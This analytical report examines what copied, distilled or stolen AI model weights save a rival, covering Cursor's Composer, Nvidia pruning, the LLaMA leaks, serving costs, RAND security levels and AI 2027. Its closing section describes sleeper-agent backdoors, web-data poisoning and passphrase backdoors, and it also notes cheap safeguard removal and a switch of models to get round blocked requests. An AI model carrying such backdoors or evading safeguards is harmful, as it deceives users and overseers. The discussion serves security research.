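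Some Chinese sources discuss distillation more openly. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviewed Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that distillation had become essential to the rise of Chinese models. A Fudan University researcher quoted by CNAS has called on Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts".

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends the companies but accepts that distillation can be a shortcut. It credits their main advances to original work, including a DeepSeek design that reduces the cost of handling long texts. It predicts that if American countermeasures succeeded, the late stages of training would suddenly become more expensive and good synthetic data would run short. In the longer term, it expects Chinese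 developers would speed up their own research. Beren expects less disruption, even in the short term.

Developers could test these predictions by cutting off access, but one company acting alone would learn little. When Fable 5's safeguards frustrated Z.ai's attempt to collect cybersecurity data, its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model.

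## Developers who started from another company's weights

Companies that build on open-weight models provide the best available evidence of how much having a model's weights saves. They have the whole model, as a thief would, and some publish how much further training they did and what it achieved. Companies that distil a rival's model rarely admit it, so outsiders can't see what they spent afterwards.

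These cases probably overstate what a thief would save. A developer that releases weights usually also publishes working code and a technical report, and cloud companies host the popular models. Someone who stole a closed model's weights might have none of this, and couldn't ask the originator for help. In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one writer points out that the file would at least list the model's tensors (its blocks of numbers) with their sizes and probably their names, so the thief could guess much of the design. Another recalls that Google's open model Gemma took a fair amount of work to run properly, even with a paper describing it and an existing but faulty implementation. But the thief would have a better model than anyone can download for free.

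### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model Moonshot had released in January. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi weights. According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, the company's own additional training accounted for 85 percent of that model's compute.

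The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* describes the 85 percent as a share of the compute budget. That budget must include Moonshot's computing as well as Cursor's, because Cursor never paid for Kimi's pre-training. On this measure, the weights saved Cursor 25 percent of the total training compute for Composer 2 and 15 percent for Composer 2.5. Cursor skipped the same work both times, but the percentage fell because Cursor did more training of its own. It used three times Kimi's training compute for Composer 2 and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5.

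Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot's papers report 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training for Kimi K2 and about 15 trillion more for K2.5. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost roughly $9 million to $10 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 would then have cost about $54 million, and probably more, since chips do less work per second during reinforcement learning.

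These amounts leave out experiments. If final runs took 10 to 23 percent of Moonshot's development compute, as they did at the three companies with known accounts, Moonshot spent roughly $40 million to $100 million on compute to develop K2.5. Cursor benefited from Moonshot's experiments without paying for them, but it also had to run its own. If those were as large relative to its training as Moonshot's were, Cursor still saved 15 percent of its total development compute.

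Cursor saved more calendar time. It released Composer 2 within about two months of K2.5, less time than many developers need for pre-training alone. It was this fast partly because it had already built two earlier Composer models and the systems for training them.

#### What the further training achieved

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued Kimi's pre-training on a dataset of mostly code, then extended the length of text the model could handle and briefly fine-tuned it on programming tasks. Cursor then trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning in copies of the environment its customers work in.

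| Test (percent) | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual, fixing bugs | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| CursorBench, version 3 | 36.0 | | 61.3 | |

The size of the improvement depends on the test. Composer 2 beat Kimi by 25 points on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' programming sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it was less than one point ahead of the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Cursor argues that public tests are poor guides to real programming work, and it may be right. But CursorBench closely resembles the tasks Composer trained on, so 25 points is likely the most favourable estimate of how much Cursor's training improved on Kimi.

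Composer 2.5 improved on both public tests. Cursor gave it 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it gave Composer 2, according to The Decoder. It roughly matches Claude Opus 4.7 on both tests, though GPT-5.5 is 13 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. Cursor, which got its starting weights for free, came close to the leading models in one field after using several times as much computing as the original developer had used to train those weights.

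Cursor could choose among several models, an advantage that a thief would lack. Its team tested Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5. DeepSeek's model was better at keeping track of changes to a file and at predicting Cursor's own code. Kimi did better on a test of programming knowledge, scoring 83.2 percent to DeepSeek's 68.9 percent, and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team ignored tests of agentic programming at this stage because reinforcement learning changes those scores so much. It also tried its pre-training method on a small Qwen model, another with free weights, and found that better predictions of code led to better results after reinforcement learning.

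### Nvidia's smaller models

Composer took a lot of computing because Cursor wanted a model that was better at programming than Kimi. A developer that wants a smaller model than the original can save far more computing. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at Nvidia started with a model of 15 billion parameters and made models with 8 billion and 4 billion. They ran a small sample of text through the original to estimate which parts mattered least, removed those parts, and retrained what remained to reproduce the original's probabilities.

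Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model trained from scratch. But the total computing for all three models fell only 1.8-fold, because Nvidia still had to train the largest one. If each model would otherwise have trained on the same amount of text, the saving can be roughly calculated from the model sizes: (15 + 8 + 4) / 15 = 1.8.

A recipient that already has the large model gets nearly the whole benefit. Its saving in computing is about 25-fold, or 96 percent, rather than 40-fold, because the teacher also has to process the training text. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 48 billion operations per token, and running a 15-billion-parameter teacher adds 30 billion. This saving is relative to independently training a model of the same size as the pruned one, not the stronger 15-billion-parameter original.

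Nvidia had trained that original model itself and knew what data had gone into it. In a second paper, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), its researchers pruned models from Mistral and Meta without the original training data. The large models were less suitable as teachers on Nvidia's text than on the text they had learned from. Training each teacher on roughly 100 billion tokens of Nvidia's data before distillation helped.

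For Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model, the retraining after pruning used 380 billion tokens. By the same arithmetic, preparing the teacher added about a quarter to the computing. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can quantify the effect of missing data. The effect was modest because Nvidia had a large, high-quality dataset of its own, which a less experienced recipient would have to build or buy.

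### Retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1

Changing a model's behaviour without making it more capable takes even less work. DeepSeek-R1 refuses some questions about Chinese politics or answers them with the government's position. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics. The company then collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the retrained model kept R1's scores in mathematics and reasoning.

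Microsoft released its own retrained version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, two months later. It trained the model on about 350,000 examples on topics that R1 avoided and another 110,000 on safety. Microsoft reported that MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 percent of prompts on blocked topics, the same share as Perplexity's version and more than twice that of the original.

Neither Microsoft nor Perplexity published its computing costs. But even if Microsoft's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they would contain 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.02 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The weights saved both companies nearly the whole cost of training, because they wanted almost the same model. The savings were 15 percent for Composer 2.5, 96 percent for Nvidia's pruned model and over 99 percent for Microsoft and Perplexity, depending mainly on how much each developer wanted to change the model.

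Removing a model's safeguards is similarly cheap. For Z.ai's newest open-weight model, the computing costs a few thousand dollars, according to a joint report by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The leak of Meta's LLaMA shows how quickly outsiders can use weights that the developer didn't mean to publish. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. By March 10, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. On March 13, Stanford researchers announced that they had turned the same model into a basic assistant for under $600.

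Outsiders worked fast because Meta had published a paper on the model's design and code for running it. They still couldn't lawfully use LLaMA in commercial products, and the weights came without the training data. Developers rebuilt a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens from the description in Meta's paper and released it in April as RedPajama. Others could then try to train a similar model, but they had to pay for pre-training again.

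In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a 70-billion-parameter Mistral model online under the name Miqu. Existing software could run it immediately because Mistral had built it by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked files contained only compressed weights, with about five bits or fewer per parameter. Users converted them to the usual 16-bit format to train the model further, but couldn't recover the precision lost in compression. Mistral's chief executive called it an old model, and the company released a stronger one the next month.

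Leaked weights from a 2026 frontier model would be harder to use than LLaMA's. The smallest LLaMA model had 7 billion parameters and fit on a laptop, but the largest current models need a rack of servers.

### What it costs to run a copy

Stored at 8 bits, each parameter takes up one byte, so a model with one trillion parameters needs one terabyte of memory. A common type of GPU has 80 gigabytes:

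1,000 GB / 80 GB = 12.5, so at least 13 GPUs

Larger models need more chips, and newer chips reduce the number needed. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi's website, is a better guide to the size of a current leading model. The table gives the minimum number of chips needed just to hold the weights.

| Memory per chip | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
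| 80 GB (Nvidia H100 or H800) | 13 | 35 |
| 128 GB (Huawei Ascend 910C) | 8 | 22 |
| 288 GB (Nvidia B300) | 4 | 10 |

Storing the weights at 4 bits would roughly halve these numbers, at some risk to quality.

The GPUs also need memory for conversations in progress. Kimi K2.5 stores a compressed record of each token, with 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 70 kilobytes per token, or 7 gigabytes for a programming session of 100,000 tokens. K2.5's 1.04 trillion parameters would fill 13 GPUs at 8 bits each. Two standard servers with eight GPUs each would leave 240 gigabytes free, enough for at most 34 such sessions at once. Renting both servers at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $280,000 a year.

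A small user therefore pays mostly for memory. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers and uses Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, that would be 80 million tokens a day.

DeepSeek published figures for a much larger service than Airbnb's. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. This took an average of 1,814 H800 GPUs, which cost $87,072 at $2 per GPU per hour. DeepSeek's models generated 2,100 times as many tokens as in the Airbnb example, so at the same efficiency Airbnb's exchanges would use less than one GPU's capacity. If Airbnb used a trillion-parameter model, it would still need 13 GPUs to hold the model in memory.

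The number of GPUs a popular service needs depends far more on its number of users than on the minimum memory required to hold the model. DeepSeek's models would fit on nine GPUs at 8 bits, but DeepSeek spread each copy over 144 GPUs for generating answers and used separate groups of 32 for processing prompts. Each GPU then holds only a small part of the model, which leaves more memory for conversations, and uses the same weights for many requests at once. At DeepSeek's rate, 64 days of serving cost as much as V3's $5.6 million final training run. A year would cost about $32 million, and a service with ten times the traffic would cost roughly ten times as much.

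A thief could run the model for its own analysts or programmers on a few servers. If it wanted to compete with the original developer for customers, it would save the development cost but would need about as many chips to serve the same traffic, or more if it ran the model less efficiently.

### Moving a model to other chips

Weights are only numbers, so in principle they work on any chip with enough memory, but the software that makes them run fast is specific to the hardware. A recipient in China might have Huawei's Ascend processors instead of the Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs or Amazon chips that the model's American developer wrote its code for.

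*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how Huawei's researchers adapted DeepSeek-R1 to run on a system of 384 Ascend 910C processors. DeepSeek had published the weights in an 8-bit floating-point format that these chips don't support, so the researchers converted them to 8-bit integers and checked that the model still scored about as well. They also wrote new versions of the main operations and of the code that passes data between chips. Each processor then produced 1,943 tokens a second. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 a second for a server with eight H800s, or 1,850 per GPU. The two speeds are in the same range, but the conditions differed, so they can't be compared more precisely.

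Huawei's result suggests that a capable recipient could serve a copied model on different chips after a serious engineering effort. But Huawei had DeepSeek's published design and code, and it knew its own chips better than any customer would. A thief with an undocumented model would have to work out how the model runs before making it run quickly.

Training on different chips is harder. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend processors but could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers at its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. These attempts used the chips and software of 2025, which Huawei has since had time to improve.

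Cursor's experience helps explain the difference. During reinforcement learning, one group of machines generates the model's attempts and another updates the weights, and both need to calculate nearly the same probabilities. Kimi sends each token to a few of its specialised parts, called experts. Small rounding differences can lead the two groups of machines to choose different experts, which adds errors to training. Cursor's team therefore recorded which experts the first group chose and made the second group use the same ones. It also wrote its own low-level code, which works only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer who moved Cursor's work to Ascend processors would have to rewrite that code and recheck the arithmetic.

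### Using, improving and succeeding a model

A company that only wants to use a model gains the most from having the weights. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they use. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of such models, each of which cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

These companies have to fit a model into their own systems, which can make it hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system. Cursor may drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). It would then have to repeat much of Composer's further training on a new base model. A recipient of stolen weights faces a similar problem, since it gets no updates and has to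 steal again or switch models when the copy becomes outdated.

To improve a model, the recipient needs training data, tasks and a way to judge the results, none of which come with the weights. Cursor could supply all three from its own product. It also trained a broader model, Grok 4.5, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and contributed trillions of tokens that record how programmers and AI agents work with code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Few thieves would have anything comparable, so a typical recipient would probably achieve less than Cursor did with Composer.

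A model's original developer can usually improve it more easily than a rival that has only the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, about three months after K3. Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model is K3 with further post-training, and that it looked set to become the best open-weight model. Anyone else with K3's weights could have tried the same thing, but Moonshot also had the examples and reward systems it had used to post-train K3, and knew which methods had failed.

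Copied weights save the smallest share of compute for a developer that wants to build a successor. Cursor and SpaceXAI planned to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times Composer 2.5's total compute. Kimi's weights accounted for 15 percent of Composer 2.5's compute, which would be 1.5 percent of the larger model's. Even that saving would be hard to get, because a larger model with a different design can't simply reuse the old weights.

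For this step, Cursor needed computing power more than anything else. Grok 4.5 was trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). When SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, Cursor (2026) cited access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs as a main benefit.

A copied model can still help build its successor. Cursor used its previous model this way for Grok 4.5. Engineers specified a problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the training environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. A company could also pay for access to a rival's model for this work, but if it has the weights, no one can cut it off or limit its use.

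The missing experimental records matter most at this stage. Cursor's team found that a faster, approximate way of dividing numbers made training collapse after about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning in one 4-bit format, but caused no trouble in an 8-bit format. The team also found that a standard version of the 4-bit format was unstable, and had to change how it scaled the numbers. Someone with only Composer's finished weights would see none of these failures and could need weeks of computing to rediscover each one.

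## Security assessments: what a theft of weights would bring

Cursor, Nvidia and Airbnb used weights that were free to download. The leading American developers keep theirs private, so a rival would have to steal them. Most writing on what a thief would gain comes from people who study how to prevent such thefts.

The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), for which Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists in security and AI. It concentrates on weights because a single file combines everything expensive about a model, namely the computing, the training data and the research that made the training work. Anyone reproducing the weights needs all three, while a thief needs only the chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since it is a small amount of information that many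 employees need, and a thief might also infer it from the weights.

RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and says running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent per thousand, $78 million would pay for about 15.6 trillion tokens. That is far more than a thief's own analysts could use, but at its early 2025 rate, DeepSeek's service would have generated that many in about three months.

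In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview about the report, Nevo says a thief would bypass "at least hundreds of millions of dollars" in spending, and probably a lot more if talent and infrastructure are included. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million. But without the stolen weights, the thief would have spent less than the original developer did, because strong models are now available for free.

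### The five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the kinds of attacker that a company's defences would probably stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, summarises the resources RAND assumes each kind of attacker has.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000, several days |
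| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | up to $10,000, several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | up to $10 million, about a year, about 100 people |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

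In 2024 RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. The specialists largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The budgets also give a rough estimate of the cost of stealing the weights. A $10 million operation would cost 2 percent of what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, so it would barely reduce the saving. A $1 billion operation would cost twice what OpenAI spent, and a thief who cared only about money would do better to train a model. The budgets are upper limits, though, and a long operation might yield several models and much else. A state that wants a model for military use may not compare these costs at all.

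No leading developer publishes its security level, so the estimates come from outsiders. Dean thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 at the end of 2024 and that Google might be at level 3. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees could work with the weights, and counted a company as holding a level only if it had a 95 percent chance of resisting an attempt to take the weights within two months. In *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some well below. Thiergart co-leads a group that wants American developers to have the option of level 5 by about 2028. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3.

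These are informal judgements by people who want stronger security, and they may not be independent of one another. If level 3 is about right, the companies can probably keep out criminals but not the leading state groups, which RAND thinks can mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year. Dean's team polled security professionals at workshops and found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

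### What has become public

No theft of a leading American developer's weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. The known losses, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, were leaks that apparently began with people who were allowed to have the files.

Several reported incidents in 2026 came close to a theft of weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April, a contractor's access let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The group gained access to the model's outputs but not its weights. In September, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to help them reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

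In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The criminal complaint doesn't say what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

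The same month, the start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through other companies' software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, adds that the agents reached salary details, meeting notes and staff conversations about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents did not reach the weights or code of its AI systems, and that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the weights are better guarded than the personnel files. But the two companies dispute what happened, and a start-up's failure is weak evidence that an intelligence agency would also fail.

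Most of these cases involved know-how that leaked or could have leaked. Dean estimates that a thief would have to move about two terabytes to take a model's weights but only a kilobyte of text to take valuable research insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that losing such insights could erode a technological lead and propose a separate set of five security levels for protecting them. A rival that wants to build its own next model might prefer a few months of conversations containing such insights to the weights.

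The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Nevo describes a hacking campaign, attributed to Russian intelligence, in which the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access to more than 200 organisations. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance of a theft in the past year, and that 70 percent of such thefts would still be secret. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only to about 15 percent:

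(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.149

The copying campaigns are further evidence against a theft, since Alibaba would have had little reason to send Claude millions of requests if it already had the weights. However, a state agency could hold the weights without sharing them.

### Secret use and open use

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post, Banerjee reviews the motives for theft and finds several weaker than they look. One is selling access to the public, since the thief would have to compete with the originator on price. Banerjee also thinks the originator could easily recognise its own model if the thief offered it publicly. For example, the originator could train in a backdoor that responds only to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious service.

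Another government might buy the weights, perhaps for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts they are worth that much when free models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee also does not expect the weights to reveal much research, though a reader replied that the stored model might expose useful details of its architecture and perhaps some of its training data.

Secret use avoids most of these problems but brings in no revenue, and the price of lawful access limits its financial value. Suppose an agency wants a billion output tokens a day. At the $50 per million that Sacra lists for Fable 5.1, it would pay about $18 million a year. A stolen copy of that model would save it at most that amount, less the cost of its own servers. The agency may still prefer the copy if it can't buy access, doesn't want an American company to see its questions, or wants to train away the model's safeguards,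 but these benefits don't reduce development costs. Banerjee lists removing safeguards among the real attractions of theft.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant scenario from AI Futures Project, the thief trains the stolen model further and plans to release it under its own name. The release could earn money openly, but it would risk giving the originator a model to test.

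### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

Suppose a thief takes a model *m* months after its release and needs *d* months to put it to use. On that day the thief is *m* + *d* months behind the best released model. If it would otherwise be *L* months behind, and progress continues at a steady pace, the copy beats the alternative for

*L* − (*m* + *d*) months

After that, the thief's own models, or free ones, are as good as the copy.

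Based on Epoch AI's figures, *L* could be seven months, the average for Chinese models since 2023, or four months, the average for open-weight models in 2026. The second value is more current. It also applies to a thief with no AI industry of its own, since anyone can download open-weight models.

There is less evidence for *d*. *AI 2027* assumes the thief needs about a month to run the copy almost as efficiently as the originator could. Cursor took up to two months to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, though that time included a lot of further training. An undocumented model on unfamiliar chips could take longer than either.

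| When the thief takes the model | *m* | *d* | Months behind on first use | Useful life if *L* = 7 | Useful life if *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | −2 | 1 | −1 | 8 months | 5 months |
| On release day | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Two months after release | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 months | none |
| Four months after release | 4 | 3 | 7 | none | none |

In the first row the thief has the model running a month before the public does, although the originator has had it for longer.

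As the lag shortens, the benefit of a stolen copy falls faster than its useful life. The copy's lead over the alternative shrinks steadily to zero, so the average lead is half its first-day size. If the weights are stolen on release day and the lag is seven months, the thief has an average lead of three months for six months. If the lag is four months, the average lead is a month and a half for three months, which makes the total benefit a quarter as large.

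The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the frontier has been gaining roughly two points a month. A model stolen on release day and running a month later would start about six points ahead of the best free model and lose that lead in three months. Six points is about three quarters of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Nevo suggested in the interview that a theft might give an attacker "years of advantage". That is hard to believe for general economic use when free models are this close behind. Nevo was more worried about someone using a dangerous model to do harm. A stolen model keeps its value for that purpose, because a better model elsewhere doesn't make it less dangerous.

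A thief could keep its copy up to date by stealing repeatedly. If it took a new model on release day every three months and needed a month to put each into use, it would stay one to four months behind. But Dean expects the American government to learn of a theft within about a month, and the victim to raise its security to level 4 in response. Banerjee thinks the attackers may have only one chance, but acknowledges that they could well have many. The other way to keep up is to learn to build models, and the stolen model would help somewhat as a teacher for the thief's own.

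### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, contains the most detailed forecast of a theft. In its scenario, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. Chinese intelligence considers stealing OpenBrain's Agent-1 in 2026 but worries that it will get only one chance. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. By the autumn DeepCent is two months behind.

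Under the simple rule, DeepCent would instead be back at its old lag seven or eight months after the theft, because an unchanged copy of Agent-2 would by then be at least seven months old. DeepCent stays close in the scenario mainly because it uses Agent-2 to do research. The two-month lag also understates how far behind DeepCent is, because AI is advancing so much faster by then that two months brings far more progress than before.

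The forecast depends heavily on the thief's computing power. DeepCent has the equivalent of about two million H100 chips, half as many as OpenBrain, and only because the Chinese government has pooled much of the country's supply. A single company such as MiniMax, which spent less than a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic in 2025, would be much worse off. DeepCent's chips are also older and of mixed types, and in the scenario Agent-2 does much of the work of making them run well. The writers consider the forecast much less grounded after 2026, and think AI could plausibly advance up to five times faster or slower in 2027 than they describe.

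### A copy that does AI research

Using stolen weights for research best combines secrecy with a large return, because the thief needs no customers and can keep the model in its own data centres. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is valuable to steal if it greatly speeds up AI research, and perhaps not otherwise.

*AI 2027* measures this effect with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that researchers using the model make as much progress on algorithms in one week as they would in three weeks without it. Better algorithms account for about half of current AI progress and more computing for the rest, so a multiplier *a* raises the overall pace to

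0.5*a* + 0.5

times its normal level. Agent-2's multiplier of 3 doubles the overall pace. Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5 raises it by only a quarter.

This gives a rough value for the copy. If a thief spends *B* dollars a year on development and the copy multiplies its overall pace by *p* for *t* years, then buying the same extra progress in the ordinary way would cost about

*B* × (*p* − 1) × *t*

If a model cost $1 billion to train and doubles the pace of progress for six months, a copy is worth about $108 million to a developer with Z.ai's reported development compute budget of $216 million a year. That is about a tenth of the training cost. The copy is worth the full training cost to a developer that spends $2 billion a year, and $5 billion to one that spends $10 billion. The formula is crude. It understates the copy's value because doubling progress takes more than twice the money, and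 overstates it because the chips that run the copy are not available for experiments.

The stolen weights of a model already on sale would be worth much less to a rival, because it can get research help from the model without them, as Alibaba did with Claude. The large values apply only to models that the originator keeps for itself, and the originator runs the same model on more chips. If both companies double their pace, the thief's lag stops growing, but the theft alone doesn't let it overtake the originator.

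## Tests of copied models: what has to be checked again

A thief needs a month or more to put stolen weights to use, and spends part of that time testing them. A company that has trained a student model on a rival's outputs also has to test it. Both want to know whether the copy performs as well as it should, behaves acceptably and suits the intended job, and whether anyone has planted hidden behaviour in it. The original developers publish long reports on their own tests, and a recipient that could trust those reports would avoid much of this work.

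An intact copy of the weights is the same model as the original, so it should get the same test scores under the same conditions. A model trained on the original's outputs is a new model with a different base, so the original's scores are only a target for it to match.

### Performance

When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own cloud servers, it has to work out how to set the model up correctly, much as a holder of copied weights would. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI chose the 8-bit format over another numerical format. Z.ai seemed to use the 8-bit format for its own customers. To check the setup, CAISI repeated two tests, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, and reproduced the scores Z.ai had published. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics.

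Someone with the weights can cheaply check for a faulty installation by comparing their copy's scores with the published ones. But a thief might not have the recommended settings, and then couldn't easily tell whether a low score came from a wrong setting or a damaged file.

The same scores are a poor guide to how good the model is. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

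| Test (percent) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, contest mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |

V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but fell 14 to 17 points behind on the other three. The PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. DeepSeek may also have chosen to report tests that suited its model, whereas CAISI chose its tests in advance. Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

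A student trained on outputs needs broader testing, because it can be strong in one skill and weak in a neighbouring one. Kimi K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 on general benchmarks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. If The Decoder is right that Claude's filters kept cyber material out of K3's training data, a recipient can expect gaps wherever the teacher refused to answer, and would have to test each skill separately to find them.

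### Hidden behaviour

An originator's published results don help a rival find a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The originator wouldn't mention a backdoor it had planted to catch thieves, and it wouldn't know about one the model had picked up by accident. Soviet physicists rechecked stolen data on the atomic bomb partly because they feared deliberate errors, and a thief of model weights has the same reason to be suspicious.

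In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a backdoor can survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Neither further training by imitation nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoor. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more exactly, which made the backdoor harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a model can pass a standard safety evaluation because it behaves well until the right context appears.

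Planting a backdoor doesn't require access to the originator's systems. Staheli (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described how an attacker can slip malicious text into the public web pages that models are trained on. In October 2025, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much text this takes by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

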